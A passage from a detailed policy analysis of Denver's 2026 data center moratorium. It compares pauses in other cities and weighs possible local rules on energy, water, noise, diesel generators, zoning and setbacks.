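Denver's moratorium could just move data centers to neighboring communities, which would get the buildings and the tax revenue, while Denver residents would still share Xcel's grid and much of the region's air. Aurora is the obvious place to look for this, because it adjoins Denver, has more open land and didn't pause applications until November.

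The timing gives little support to the idea that Denver's moratorium pushed data centers into the suburbs. Aurora had five data centers in its development process by June, within weeks of the moratorium's start. Developers could have been reacting to Mayor Mike Johnston's announcement in February, but finding land and preparing plans usually takes longer than four months. Kiowa County Press also reported that a campus of more than 177 MW was already under construction in Aurora. In Parker, another suburb, Flexential's data center was under construction by August.

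Denver also had few projects to lose. The only known ones were CoreSite's second and third buildings, and the company hasn't announced that it will move them.

Trident's two suburban buildings would have averaged 430,000 square feet each, more than twice the size of the largest of the five data centers that occupied a whole building in Denver's March count. Even parcels the size of CoreSite's were scarce in Denver before the moratorium, so a company that needed 108 acres would have had trouble finding them there.

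The Federation of American Scientists counted five hyperscale data centers proposed or under construction in Colorado, and none in operation. Together they could use about as much electricity as 84 percent of the state's households. Projects that large need big sites and major power connections, so Denver's moratorium probably had little effect on their locations.

None of this rules out displacement. A company that rejected Denver before contacting the city would not appear in Denver's permit records. To find such companies, researchers could compare site searches and early inquiries in Denver and its suburbs before and after February 2026, or ask developers which places they had considered. They would also have to separate the moratorium's effect from the growth in demand for data centers everywhere.

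The evidence so far suggests that Denver's pause moved few projects, if any. It may have influenced nearby politics more, since Jefferson County and Aurora have passed their own pauses, but Trident explains Aurora's vote better than Denver's example does.

Projects could also shift from Aurora to Denver in 2027. If Denver let its moratorium expire on May 21, Aurora's would still have about four months left. During that time, a developer with a project small enough for a Denver industrial site could apply in Denver under the old code. That gives Denver another reason to avoid a gap between its moratorium and its new rules.

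### Charlotte, Minneapolis and Seattle

Charlotte, North Carolina, started with a much shorter pause than Denver's. Its council voted unanimously on June 8 for a 150-day moratorium that exempted projects it had already approved, according to Fahey (2026) in *Data center pause highlights growth debate*. The city planned to spend the first 75 days studying data centers and the last 75 proposing any changes to its code.

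In Charlotte, a community focus group met with technical experts on July 9, a month after the vote. The city also held six engagement sessions, set up a task force that was to meet seven times, and worked with the World Resources Institute, a research organization, on a report about environmental effects. The report doesn't recommend specific changes to Charlotte's rules.

The city still needed more time. Staff raised a possible extension on September 14, and the council held a hearing on October 12. On October 26, the council extended the moratorium until no later than October 18, 2027, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The pause could now last 497 days, more than three times as long as originally planned. During the extension, the city intends to hire a consultant to help write detailed policy language, and the task force will finish its recommendations.

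Charlotte's experience makes an extension in Denver look more likely, since Denver took 139 days to name its working group. If Denver's moratorium lasted as long as Charlotte's could, it would run to September 30, 2027. Work on an extension also has to start early. Charlotte's staff discussed one publicly 52 days before the pause was due to end, and the council approved it 10 days before that date. In Denver, 52 days before the deadline is March 30, 2027, when the working group may still be deliberating.

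Charlotte's pause might also cover new telephone exchanges, which Denver's moratorium exempts. Charlotte's zoning code puts data centers in the same category as telephone switching systems, called "telecommunications and data storage facilities."

The Minneapolis city council approved a pause on June 25, according to Longworth's *Minneapolis data center development pause approved by city council* (2026). Unlike Charlotte's pause, it expired after the mayor vetoed a new ordinance. Earlier in the year, Maine's governor vetoed the country's first statewide moratorium on large data centers, which both chambers of the legislature had passed, according to McGuireWoods' *Maine's Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026).

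Denver's mayor, Johnston, also has a veto, but he is unlikely to use it on a short extension, which his office has already agreed to if the city needs one. A dispute over permanent rules seems more plausible. A council majority that shared Councilman Paul Kashmann's doubts about data centers could pass a package that Johnston wouldn't sign, possibly after the moratorium had ended.

Seattle's council voted unanimously on June 9 for a one-year emergency moratorium that covers only data centers with more than 20 megavolt-amperes of electrical capacity, which is comparable to the load of 16,000 homes, according to The Seattle Times. For a data center, a megavolt-ampere is close to a megawatt. The city is using the time to study the effects of large data centers, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*.

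DE3, at 18 MW plus cooling, would be almost exactly at Seattle's size threshold. Denver's moratorium seems to have no minimum size, so it avoids such borderline cases, but it also stops small data centers that Seattle's allows and that might do little harm.

A size limit can encourage developers to build just under it or to divide a project into several buildings. Montgomery County, Maryland, addressed the second problem in its 18-month moratorium by applying its 25 MW limit to the combined demand of a group of facilities (S&P Global, 2026). CoreSite's three Denver buildings would exceed that limit if they counted as a group, with a combined demand of about 66 MW, although DE3 alone would not.

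Seattle's threshold exempted smaller data centers, but Councilmember Debora Juarez said she would stop AI and data center development entirely if she could.

### How many places have passed one

More cities adopted moratoriums in the fall. Milwaukee's council unanimously approved one in October to create the "right regulatory rules," according to Jannene (2026), in *Council Unanimously Approves Data Center Moratorium*. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill in March to stop construction of new data centers nationally. *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a review by the law firm WilmerHale, describes these measures as part of a broader movement and notes that developers have a growing range of legal challenges against them.

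Nationally, one tracker counted 69 jurisdictions in May 2026, and an October report counted nearly 500. Local opposition grew quickly over the summer, but the sevenfold difference measures that growth only if both lists used the same rules.

Small choices about what to include can change such a total a lot. As of mid-October, Aurora had rejected a moratorium but voted to write new restrictions, so it would belong on a list of places restricting data centers but not on a list of moratoriums. Larimer County's pause was due to end in August, so it would belong on a list of every moratorium ever passed but might not belong on a list of those in force. Maine would count only if the list included measures that failed.

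The Colorado Municipal League's count of 18 pauses includes only cities and towns. Adding Larimer, Logan and Jefferson counties would bring the total to at least 21. None of these totals measures how much construction the pauses prevented. Larimer County had no applications to stop, for example, while Seattle was responding to proposals.

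## Rules Denver could write on energy and water

Denver has not yet adopted any data center rules, and the working group had published no recommendations by early December 2026. Government Technology, citing a presentation, reported in May that the group would study zoning, energy use, cooling systems and renewable energy. The ordinance also requires the group to address water consumption, according to Cole.

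Advocacy groups have proposed rules, mostly for the state to adopt, and other governments have put some into effect. Denver could not copy all of them, because its council has far more control over buildings than over the companies that supply their electricity and water.

### What the city can regulate

The council adopts Denver's building codes, including an energy code based on the International Energy Conservation Code, a model that cities across the country use. Recent editions of the model apply parts of ASHRAE 90.4, an engineering standard that limits how much electricity a data center's design may lose in cooling and power equipment. A new data center in Denver should therefore already face some efficiency check, although Cole writes that the city has no energy requirements for data centers. The check covers only the design, not how much electricity the cooling plant uses once it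 is running.

Energize Denver, the city's program for large existing buildings, regulates how much energy they actually use. Owners must report it every year, and the city can fine those who miss their targets. The usual target is energy use per square foot, which works badly for a data center. At half load, DE3's computing equipment would use about 460 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year, while an ordinary office uses around 20. If CoreSite then filled the building, the figure would double, even if the cooling had become more efficient. The program already treats manufacturing buildings differently from offices, so the city could write a separate target for data centers.

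Any such target could be challenged in court. In 2024, apartment, hotel and commercial property groups sued over Energize Denver and a similar state rule, arguing that federal law on equipment efficiency overrides both. A data center company could make the same argument against a limit that effectively dictated which air conditioners it bought. Denver could more easily defend a limit that companies could meet in several ways.

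The Public Utilities Commission (PUC) regulates Xcel but has no authority over water, and a board appointed by the mayor sets Denver Water's prices and rules. The council can't write either set of rules, but it could require a developer to submit a water or energy plan before the city approves a building. AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, an advocacy guide, suggests that local governments reject applications that don't comply with the city's or county's own water and energy plans.

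### Efficiency limits

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A data center that draws 12 MW, with 10 MW for computers and 2 MW for overhead, has a PUE of 1.2.

A PUE limit suits colocation data centers because their owners choose the cooling equipment but leave the choice of servers to customers. Germany's 2023 Energy Efficiency Act, as passed, set a limit of 1.2 for data centers that open from July 2026 and gave operators two years after opening to meet it. Under that limit, DE3 at full load could use up to 3.6 MW for everything besides computing.

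But a building's PUE can get worse even when it uses less power. Suppose customers replace those 10 MW of servers with new ones that do the same work on 5 MW, and the overhead falls only from 2 MW to 1.5 MW. The building's total drops from 12 MW to 6.5 MW, but its PUE rises from 1.2 to 1.3. A new building can also have a high PUE while it is still half empty. Denver could apply the limit at a stated load or, as Germany did, give operators time to fill their buildings.

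A PUE limit would also encourage evaporative cooling, which uses less electricity. If Denver adopted a PUE limit without also limiting water use, it could end up with more buildings like DE3.

### Renewable power by the year or by the hour

A data center in Denver can't choose a cleaner utility than Xcel, but it can put solar panels on its roof, join one of Xcel's renewable programs or buy certificates for renewable power generated elsewhere. Rooftop panels would supply only a small share of the power it needs. At DE3, panels covering 85,000 square feet, half of the data center's floor area, would average about 0.3 MW over a year, less than 2 percent of its full computing load.

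Most of the renewable power would have to come from somewhere else, so a rule would need to specify whether supply must match use over a year or in every hour. Suppose an 18 MW data center uses 432 megawatt-hours a day and buys the full output of a solar farm that produces the same amount. If the farm produces it all in ten hours of daylight, the data center uses 180 megawatt-hours of it and the rest goes to other customers. In the other 14 hours, the data center draws 252 megawatt-hours from whatever plants are running. Its power would count as 100 percent renewable under yearly matching but only 42 percent under hourly matching.

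Yearly matching is cheaper and easier to check, but it may change little if companies can buy certificates from existing wind farms. One of the state's failed bills would have required power from new renewable sources, according to The Gazette's *Tapped*.

Hourly matching would probably cut emissions more, but the state is better placed to require it. The PUC oversees what Xcel builds, and a company could argue that a city rule on power supply intrudes on state regulation. CRES's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a position statement from a Colorado renewable energy group, calls for a state requirement that data centers' power meet Colorado's emission targets. Denver could more safely require operators to publish their hourly match and press for stricter terms in the PUC's tariff case, which it has already joined.

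### Batteries, peak hours and waste heat

A data center that used less power when demand is highest would be cheaper for Xcel to serve. A colocation company can't easily switch off its customers' servers to help the grid, but it could run them on batteries. Cutting demand by 5 MW for four hours takes 20 megawatt-hours of storage, far more than a data center needs to keep running until its generators start. An opinion article in Westword describes batteries that can last up to 100 hours and suggests that data center owners could sell stored power back to the grid.

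Whether that pays depends largely on Xcel's prices, which the PUC approves. Denver's fire code sets safety rules for large batteries, so the city could make them easier or harder to install. It could also require new data centers to include space and wiring for batteries.

At half load, DE3's servers would give off about 9 MW of heat day and night, close to senior housing, apartments and a clinic. The Westword article notes that many cities already pipe heat to groups of buildings. The National Western Center, an events campus near DE3, for example, heats and cools buildings using energy from a sewer main.

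Heat from a data center is often only lukewarm, so the buildings receiving it may need heat pumps to make it useful. Someone also has to pay for the pipes, and demand for heat falls in summer. Germany's law required new data centers to reuse at least 10 percent of their energy, and later ones 20 percent, with exceptions. Denver could start by requiring developers to install the connections and offer the heat to neighbors. In a building with cooling towers, reuse would also save water, because the towers would have less heat to remove.

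### Denver Water's rules

Denver Water's main rule for cooling requires customers to recycle the water at least once before discharging it, according to Cole's *As Drought Deepens, Colorado Still Has No Rules*. Almost any cooling tower would pass, since towers circulate the same water repeatedly. The rule mainly stops buildings from running drinking water past hot equipment once and then sending it to the sewer.

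New customers also pay a one-time charge for the capacity they need. Denver Water's *System Development Charges* lists data centers among the users that may have to pay by volume if they need more water than is typical for the size of their connection. Inside the city, that one-time charge is $29,710 for each acre-foot (about 326,000 gallons) of treated water they need a year. A new data center using about 129 acre-feet a year, the amount CoreSite expects DE3 to use, would owe roughly $3.8 million.

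Aurora appears to charge much more than Denver for water connections. Water Education Colorado gives the example of a data center in Aurora that uses 10,000 gallons a day and pays a $1.1 million connection fee. At Denver's price, it would pay about $333,000.

Large users in Denver also get a water budget. If they exceed it, they can keep drawing water but must pay a penalty, which the utility puts toward more capacity.

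Denver Water took no position on Senate Bill 102, which would have required reports of water use. Its spokesperson, Todd Hartman, told Cole that such reporting was "a positive step," but that the utility approached statewide policy on local matters "with great caution." He estimated that DE3 would use 235,000 gallons a day, slightly above CoreSite's maximum of 230,000 and far more than the other data centers Denver Water serves, which use around 10,000.

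### The 2026 drought

On March 25, Denver Water's board declared a Stage 1 drought and set a goal of cutting water use by 20 percent. Snowpack in the South Platte part of its collection system had peaked at 42 percent of normal, the lowest peak on record, according to Denver Water (2026). From April through July, streamflow was the lowest in 110 years of records, according to Platte Canyon Water and Sanitation District's *Drought update* (2026).

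By July, customers had cut their use by only about 2 percent, according to *Denver Water's 1.5 million customers are falling way short of drought-cutting goals* (Booth, 2026). The board then banned lawn watering from October 1. Over the next 11 days, water use was 34 percent below the five-year average, according to utility figures reposted in Coyote Gulch's *October 12, 2026, water supply and water use update* (2026). Reservoirs were still only 67 percent full, compared with the usual 90 percent. In August, staff had projected that storage could fall to 60 percent before the 2027 runoff, according to *Lawn Watering Ends in Denver on October 1* (Best, 2026).

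The lawn-watering ban continues until the board lifts it, so it may still be in force in the spring, when residents want to turn their sprinklers back on and the working group may still be writing its recommendations. In early October, the ban helped cut water use by about 50 million gallons a day. The DE3 data center's maximum use would equal less than half of 1 percent of that reduction. Homeowners face fines starting at $500 for watering their lawns, so the comparison may not persuade them that DE3's use is minor.

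Data centers must also try to cut their water use by 20 percent, according to Westword's *Data centers, golf courses and fountains*. That goal makes little sense for DE3, which has no past use to measure a cut against and will need more water as customers move in.

The drought surcharge is also small for a business of this size. Customers pay an extra $1.10 per 1,000 gallons above their average winter use, and $2.20 once they are more than 15,000 gallons a month above it. A data center that used a million gallons above its winter average in a summer month would pay about $2,200 extra.

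### Dry cooling and the water that power plants use

At its design maximum, DE3 would use about 2 liters of water on site for each kilowatt-hour its computers use, a ratio called water usage effectiveness (WUE). Senate Bill 102 included a limit of 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour, according to *Water and Datacenters* (Bean, 2026), a presentation from the environmental group Western Resource Advocates. Under that limit, a building of DE3's size could use about 46,000 gallons a day at full load, a fifth of DE3's planned maximum. A numerical limit would be more reliable than a rule requiring closed-loop cooling, because a closed loop can still release its heat through a cooling tower, which evaporates water.

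CRES wants to ban evaporative cooling at hyperscale data centers. The usual objection is that dry cooling, which relies on fans and compressors, uses more electricity and so shifts some water use to power plants. *Dispelling Myths* (Miller, 2026) puts power plants' water use at 800 gallons per megawatt-hour for coal, 300 for natural gas and nearly zero for wind and solar.

A data center running 10 MW of computers all day might have a PUE of 1.2 and a WUE of 2 liters per kilowatt-hour with evaporative cooling. With dry cooling, it would use no water on site, but its PUE might be 1.35. The actual figures would vary with the design and the weather.

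| Per day | Evaporative cooling | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Total electricity | 288 MWh | 324 MWh |
| Water used on site | 126,800 gallons | 0 |
| On-site and power plant water, if all power comes from coal | 357,200 gallons | 259,200 gallons |
| On-site and power plant water, if all power comes from gas | 213,200 gallons | 97,200 gallons |
| On-site and power plant water, if all power comes from wind and solar | 126,800 gallons | 0 |

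In this example, dry cooling reduces total water use whatever the power source, by 27 percent even with coal. With coal power, the saving would disappear only if dry cooling raised the PUE to about 1.86. The objection is right that some water use moves to power plants, but most of the saving remains.

The extra electricity is a bigger drawback. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, it would cost about $1.05 million a year, or roughly $23 for every 1,000 gallons saved on site. A $2.20 surcharge is far too small to change an operator's choice. The connection charge could matter more. With evaporative cooling, the building would need about 142 acre-feet a year, and the charge for that would be $4.2 million at Denver Water's price. Dry cooling also needs the most power on hot afternoons, when Xcel's other customers are running their air conditioners.

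State energy director Will Toor, citing projections from Western Resource Advocates, told The Gazette that in ten years data centers might use about 6,000 acre-feet of water a year for cooling, or 0.1 percent of what Colorado consumes. They could use up to 20 percent of the state's electricity if the market grows quickly. Dry cooling saves water but uses more electricity, which by these projections is the larger statewide problem. But Toor also said that badly placed data centers can strain local water supplies, and a city ordinance would protect Denver's supply.

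### Recycled water and caps

A data center could use recycled water instead of drinking water in its cooling towers. Xcel's Cherokee power station, north of the city, already cools with recycled water from Denver Water. DE3 could have used it too, but CoreSite "elected not to cover the infrastructure costs" of extending the supply to the site, Hartman told Cole.

Denver Water's prices give companies little reason to build such a connection. Its charge for nonpotable water is $26,930 per acre-foot, only 9 percent below the charge for treated water. For a building with DE3's expected use, the difference would be about $360,000, which wouldn't pay for much new pipe under city streets. The city could require new data centers to use recycled water if a supply line is close enough. But any recycled water that evaporates is no longer available for parks or for farms downstream.

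A WUE limit lets a building use twice as much water if its computers use twice as much electricity. A cap in gallons would limit total water use, but the city would need a sensible way to enforce it. Cutting off the cooling water could shut down servers that hospitals and emergency services depend on. It would be safer to stop the operator from adding customers until it installs dry cooling for the additional load.

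A cap on water use should cover the hottest days as well as the year's total. Loudoun Water in Virginia serves more than 300,000 people and dozens of data centers, but *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* finds that even a utility that size could run short of capacity in summer if all the data centers used evaporative cooling.

Denver could also require companies to offset the water they use, for instance by paying to replace lawns or repair leaking pipes elsewhere. Bean describes a resolution in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, that focuses on publicly funded projects and calls for data centers to offset all their on-site water use. Denver would have to check that the savings were real and wouldn't have happened anyway, especially now that the drought has stopped lawn watering.

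### Why measurement matters

Denver can't enforce a limit on water or electricity without reliable readings. Hartman told Cole "We don't know" when asked what share of DE3's water would evaporate. CoreSite estimates that about 75 percent of its cooling water evaporates. Estimates of total water use also differ. The Federation of American Scientists assumes 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour and a building at full capacity, which would mean about 205,000 gallons a day for 18 MW, nearly twice the average CoreSite expects.

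The federation wants Colorado to collect monthly reports from data centers that use an average of 10 MW or more. Operators would report their average and peak electricity use, any electricity they generated on site, and how much water they took in and discharged. The state health department would publish the results within 60 days, combining or anonymizing them where necessary to protect trade secrets.

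Operators that failed to report could face fines of up to $10,000 per violation. An operator that missed reports for three months in a row, or for four months in a year, and then ignored the state's inquiries for 90 days would lose the right to new grid connections. The fines would be minor for a company that spent more than $250 million on a building. Losing future connections would be a stronger threat, but only to a company that wanted to expand.

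Two details could weaken the proposal in Denver. At half load, DE3 would draw around 10 MW including cooling, so it might fall just below the threshold. The federation also suggests combining figures by county, and Denver is a single county. If only a few data centers there were large enough to report, the state would have to either reveal roughly what each used or publish almost nothing.

Public reporting can reveal how much water data centers use, but only if operators file. In The Dalles, Oregon, new public reports showed that Google's data centers used about 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40 percent of the city's consumption, according to *Thirst for Data*, a University of Colorado report. In Texas, only about 30 percent of data centers comply with mandatory water surveys, according to MATR's *How two cities balance economy and community needs on data centers* (2026). A reporting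 law therefore needs someone to check who has filed and penalize those who haven't.

Since July 1, 2026, Utah has required water use reports from new data centers larger than 10,000 square feet that plan to use at least 75 acre-feet of water a year, according to the Utah Division of Water Rights' *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting*. A new building with DE3's expected water use would have to report. The version of Senate Bill 102 that Cole describes would not have covered it, because its reporting rule applied only above 30 MW.

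Denver can act without waiting for the state. Energize Denver already collects yearly energy figures from large buildings, and the council could require data centers to also report their water use and the electricity that reaches their computers. The city could then calculate each building's power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water usage effectiveness (WUE). Asking existing data centers for the same figures would show whether DE3 is as unusual as it appears.

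### The industry's objections

Operators have a commercial reason to keep their figures private, because a competitor could use monthly electricity data to estimate how full a building is and how fast the operator is adding customers. Utilities sometimes withhold them too. When Water Education Colorado asked about the water needs of the large QTS data center in Aurora, an Aurora Water official declined to give specifics.

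Secrecy is harder to justify for a colocation building, because one total for dozens of customers reveals little about any of them. CoreSite has also published DE3's maximum power and water use. Denver could protect the information that is still confidential by requiring monthly reports to the city but publishing only each building's yearly totals. That would give residents more detail than a countywide figure without showing competitors monthly changes in demand.

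The industry also objects to the cost. A coalition of data center companies called Senate Bill 102 a major obstacle to new investment, The Gazette reports. The Independence Institute, a free-market research group in Denver, argued that the cost of meeting the rival bill's clean energy conditions would drive developers away.

Experience elsewhere in Colorado suggests that limits on water, at least, don't keep data centers away. Aurora doesn't permit new buildings that rely on evaporative cooling, but QTS built there using another system, and the city had five more projects under review in June. In Colorado Springs, the developer of Project Taurus promises to use no water for daily cooling. These examples are less informative about Denver, where land is scarcer and projects are smaller. They also don't show that companies would accept hourly renewable matching, which could cost them much more.

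CoreSite argues that a shared data center uses less energy than dozens of companies running servers in their own offices. If strict rules made shared space scarce or expensive, some businesses might keep their inefficient server rooms, which a data center ordinance might not cover. Denver could reduce that risk by setting limits that a well-designed data center can meet and phasing them in for existing data centers.

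## Rules Denver could write on noise, diesel generators and siting

A data center's large cooling and ventilation fans run day and night. Chillers (industrial refrigeration machines) and transformers add a lower hum. Diesel generators are much louder but normally run only during tests and power failures. In an August interview with Denver7, Mayor Mike Johnston asked whether a data center could be next door to a home without disturbing someone "reading at 9 o'clock at night" or a baby's afternoon nap.

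Denver already limits this kind of noise. At most homes, the limit is 55 decibels from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and 50 overnight, according to the City of Denver's *Noise Program*, so the looser daytime limit would still apply to Johnston's reader at 9 p.m. The ordinance covers continuing or recurring noise that crosses from one property to another. It has 18 exemptions, including snow removal and emergency sirens. A data center rule should specify whether generators are exempt during a power failure.

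### How decibels add up

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound power, although most people hear it as roughly twice as loud. The city puts rainfall at 40 decibels, ordinary speech at 60 and busy traffic at 80.

Two machines that each produce 70 decibels produce about 73 together, not 140. Combining N equal sources adds 10 × log₁₀(N) decibels to the level of one, so 14 equally loud engines, the number in DE3's air permit, are about 11.5 decibels louder than one. Each time the distance from a small source in the open doubles, the sound spreads over four times the area and its level drops by about 6 decibels.

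Suppose one generator in an insulated housing produces 75 decibels at 25 feet, an invented figure:

| Distance | One engine | Two engines | Fourteen engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 feet | 75 | 78 | 86 |
| 100 feet | 63 | 66 | 74 |
| 400 feet | 51 | 54 | 62 |
| 1,600 feet | 39 | 42 | 50 |

In this example, a test of two engines would exceed Denver's daytime limit at a home 100 feet away but meet it at 400 feet. If all 14 ran through a nighttime outage, the noise 1,600 feet away would still be about at the overnight limit. A real site would be more complicated because 14 engines in a row can't all be 25 feet from the same listener, and nearby walls can block sound or reflect it toward someone else.

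### Why a legal hum can disturb people

Denver measures noise on the A scale, written dB(A), which gives less weight to low-pitched sounds because the ear is less sensitive to them. A transformer typically hums at 120 hertz. If that hum reached a home at 65 decibels, a meter set to the A scale would read about 48, which is legal in Denver even at night. The C scale, written dB(C), counts low pitches almost fully, so a meter set to it would read about 65.

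Low-pitched sound also passes through walls and windows more easily than high-pitched sound. A hum can be most noticeable at night, when traffic dies down. A steady tone is often harder to ignore than a rushing sound of the same level. Long exposure to noise below 200 hertz can harm health, well-being and thinking, according to research that Vilonen and colleagues cite in their memo for the Colorado legislature.

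They also describe measurements from northern Virginia, where average afternoon noise was 28.0 decibels in neighborhoods 200 feet from data centers and 22.3 in neighborhoods two miles away. Both levels are oddly low for a suburb in the afternoon, since Denver's list puts a whisper at 20 decibels. The 5.7-decibel difference may be more reliable than the levels, but other things near the data centers, such as busier roads, could explain part of it.

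To limit hum, Weld County's *Ordinance #2026-01* (2026) has required data centers since April to stay within 65 dB(C) at the property boundary, as well as the county's ordinary dB(A) limits. Larimer County's draft rules also limit low-frequency noise and tighten the limits near homes and sensitive wildlife habitat.

Denver probably needs a second scale for measuring noise more than it needs lower limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, which reviews 42 local measures and ten agreements between governments and developers, describes a deal in Frederick County, Maryland, that limits a data center to 55 dB(A) at its boundary, where industrial zoning would have allowed 70. In Festus, Missouri, the limit is 60 decibels at a residential property line. Denver's limits for homes are already as strict as Frederick County's during the day and stricter at night.

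Enforcement is weaker. Denver investigates after someone complains, and an inspector measures the noise if possible. A 2025 change lets the city act without asking complainants how the noise affected them. Residents can use video to prove violations by trash trucks, deliveries and construction crews, but proving a hum still requires a meter reading. A short generator test may end before the inspector arrives.

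St. Louis required a data center developer to submit an independent noise report every year and to enclose noisy equipment with sound-absorbing barriers. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, has a much weaker agreement, which sets no decibel limit and restricts noise complaints to one every two years.

Colocation data centers raise the question of who is responsible for noise. Starke County, Indiana's draft ordinance, *Data Processing High Density Compute DPHDC and Digital Asset Mining* (2026), would make the property owner and the main operator jointly liable for violations, no matter which tenant's equipment caused them. A similar rule in Denver would stop a landlord from sending neighbors with noise complaints to dozens of tenants.

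Quieter equipment can prevent many of these disputes. Halving a fan's speed typically cuts its noise by about 15 decibels, so several large, slow fans can be much quieter than a few fast ones. But dry cooling needs more air than evaporative cooling and often more outdoor fans, so if Denver restricts evaporative cooling to save water, it should set the noise limits at the same time.

### Noise at DE3

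There appears to be no public noise study for DE3, so nobody outside the company can say whether it will meet Denver's noise limits. DE3's air permit allows generator tests only during the day, when the city's noise limit is looser.

The generators are the most obvious concern, but the cooling fans could matter more over a year because they will run every night.

The neighborhood is already noisy. When Oldham visited in the spring, GES Coalition organizer Alfonso Espino had to raise his voice over construction work and a train horn. Background noise can hide a hum, but it also makes violations harder to prove. Adding a 50-decibel hum to a 55-decibel street raises the reading only to about 56 decibels. An inspector would get a clearer result by measuring late at night or by comparing readings with the equipment on and off.

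### What a city can ask of generators

Denver could hold the next data center to a stricter standard than DE3's state air permit. Colorado's air pollution law generally lets local governments adopt stricter rules than the state's, and Denver could also attach conditions to zoning approval.

St. Louis and Festus required the cleaner Tier 4 engines that GES residents wanted. The federal Tier 4 limit on nitrogen oxides for generators as large as DE3's is about 0.5 grams per horsepower-hour, far below what Tier 2 allows.

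Larimer County's draft rules, summarized in its *Data Center Regulations*, would require the lowest-emitting backup generators available, as the US Environmental Protection Agency defines them. A similar rule in Denver could keep up with technology without another council vote, but developers and the city might disagree about what counts as available. Compliance would be easier to check if the rule named a specific emissions tier.

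Denver could also control when operators test their engines. St. Louis restricts diesel testing to certain weekday hours. State health officials issue dozens of air quality alerts a year, Oldham reports, and Denver could ban routine tests on alert days. It is less clear whether operators should test engines one at a time or in pairs. Testing two at once adds 3 decibels but halves the hours with an engine running. A clinic and an apartment building might prefer different hours, so the city could approve a schedule for each site after consulting the neighbors.

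Batteries could prevent some generator use. Tucson, Arizona, requires large data centers to use backup batteries before generators, according to AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council approves regulations on large scale data centers* (2026). Data centers already use batteries until their generators start, so a similar rule in Denver would change little unless it set a minimum time that batteries must run before generators start.

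DE3 would need about 20 megawatt-hours of storage to run on batteries for two hours at half load, or around 10 megawatts. The diesel engines could then stay off during shorter outages, though CoreSite would still have to test them. Vilonen and colleagues also mention fuel cells, which make electricity without burning fuel, as a possible replacement for diesel generators.

Monitors at the fence would measure the air neighbors breathe, but GES has highways and a refinery, so a high reading alone wouldn't identify the source. The city would also need monitors upwind and downwind and a log of when each engine ran. The readings would have to be hourly, because DE3's engines may run for tests during at most 4 percent of the year, even if CoreSite tests them one at a time.

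Denver could probably apply new operating rules, including testing and monitoring rules, to DE3, but it would have much more trouble ordering CoreSite to replace its engines.

### A zoning category and a hearing

Of the 42 measures in the federation's review, 23 are zoning ordinances and 14 are moratoriums. Nine define a data center in local law for the first time. Aurora, Illinois, adopted its first definition in March and stopped treating data centers as warehouses, according to The Real Deal's *Aurora passes stringent rules on data center developments* (2026).

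A definition alone would not have stopped CoreSite. If Denver had created a data center category but still allowed it by right in General Industrial districts, staff would have had to approve DE3 as a data center. Weld County's new rules require a special review in light industrial zones but only a site plan review in the two heavier industrial zones. DE3's neighbors live beside the heavier kind of zoning, so similar rules in Denver would not have required a special review of DE3.

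The Illinois ordinance also requires a public hearing and council approval. Under a rule like that, CoreSite would have had to defend its generators and cooling towers in public before the city approved them. Denver's zoning code already has a suitable procedure, special exception review, in which the Board of Adjustment holds a hearing. But officials in such hearings generally have to apply the criteria in the code, so they couldn't reject a building only because it was unpopular. Unless the council wrote criteria for noise, air pollution and nearby homes, the board might have to approve another project like DE3 despite public complaints.

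Logan County has gone further than most. Its Resolution 2026-5 replaced a moratorium of about four months and requires a special use permit for any data center of 1 MW or more. Applicants must study the project's effects on county services and wildlife, carry liability insurance and notify property owners within a mile, according to Law Week Colorado's *Data centers in Colorado*. They must also send their plans to the US Department of War, although the county has no active military installation.

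Colorado Counties, Inc.'s *Sample Regulations by County* uses Logan County's rules as its example for data centers. Those rules would have covered DE3 and given its neighbors much earlier warning. But a notice to property owners doesn't necessarily reach renters, including the tenants of the apartments across the street from DE3, so Denver would need to notify residents too. The Law Week account also mentions no decibel limit or minimum distance, so much would depend on how the county commissioners judged each study.

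### Size limits

Denver could reserve its strictest rules for large buildings, but governments disagree widely about what is large:

- Boulder County bans data centers with more than 50 kilowatts of computing power, according to Boulder County's *DC-26-0003* (2026). DE3 would have 360 times that much.
- Larimer County's draft bans those above 30 MW at peak demand. DE3 would fall in the "large" category, from 10 to 30 MW, which the draft allows in industrial zones under strict conditions.
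- In Kansas City, the dividing line is 500,000 square feet, and smaller data centers need a special use permit, KCUR (2026) reported when the city was considering the change. DE3 would have needed that permit.
- Eagan, Minnesota, paused data centers that would use more than 20 MW or be within 500 feet of residential zoning, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota's first-ever ban on data center, crypto operations approved*.

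Eagan's rule is useful for Denver because it applies to any building that meets either its size or its distance condition. DE3 would be close to the size limit, but a distance test would cover even a much smaller building near homes. Denver would still need to count a phased campus as one project, as Montgomery County, Maryland, does.

Boulder County's limit allows little more than a server room. County staff first proposed 75 kilowatts and compared that with the average daily energy use of 2.5 homes, but the comparison is correct only for 75 kilowatt-hours. Equipment drawing 75 kilowatts all day would use as much electricity as about 80 average Colorado homes. Denver should avoid confusing kilowatts with kilowatt-hours when it explains its own threshold.

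### Minimum distances

Distance reduces both noise and exhaust, and a developer can check it on a map before buying land. The federation gives one figure, from an agreement in DeKalb, Illinois. Others come from Franklin County, Indiana's *Data Center Community Fact Sheet* (2026), WKU Herald's *Fiscal Court gives final approval to data center regulations* and McPherson County, South Dakota's *Data Processing Center Amendment* (2026). With Tucson's, they range from 100 feet to a mile:

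| Place | Minimum distance | Could DE3 have complied? |
|---|---|---|
| DeKalb, Illinois | 100 feet from homes | Perhaps, with the generators somewhere else |
| Franklin County, Indiana (draft) | 300 feet in general; 500 feet for chillers and generators unless a sound study supports less | Probably not as designed |
| Warren County, Kentucky | 1,500 feet from a residential district and 500 feet from the property line | No |
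| Tucson, Arizona (large data centers) | Half a mile from residential zones and schools; 1,000 feet from commercial zones | No |
| McPherson County, South Dakota | One mile from occupied homes, schools and churches | No |

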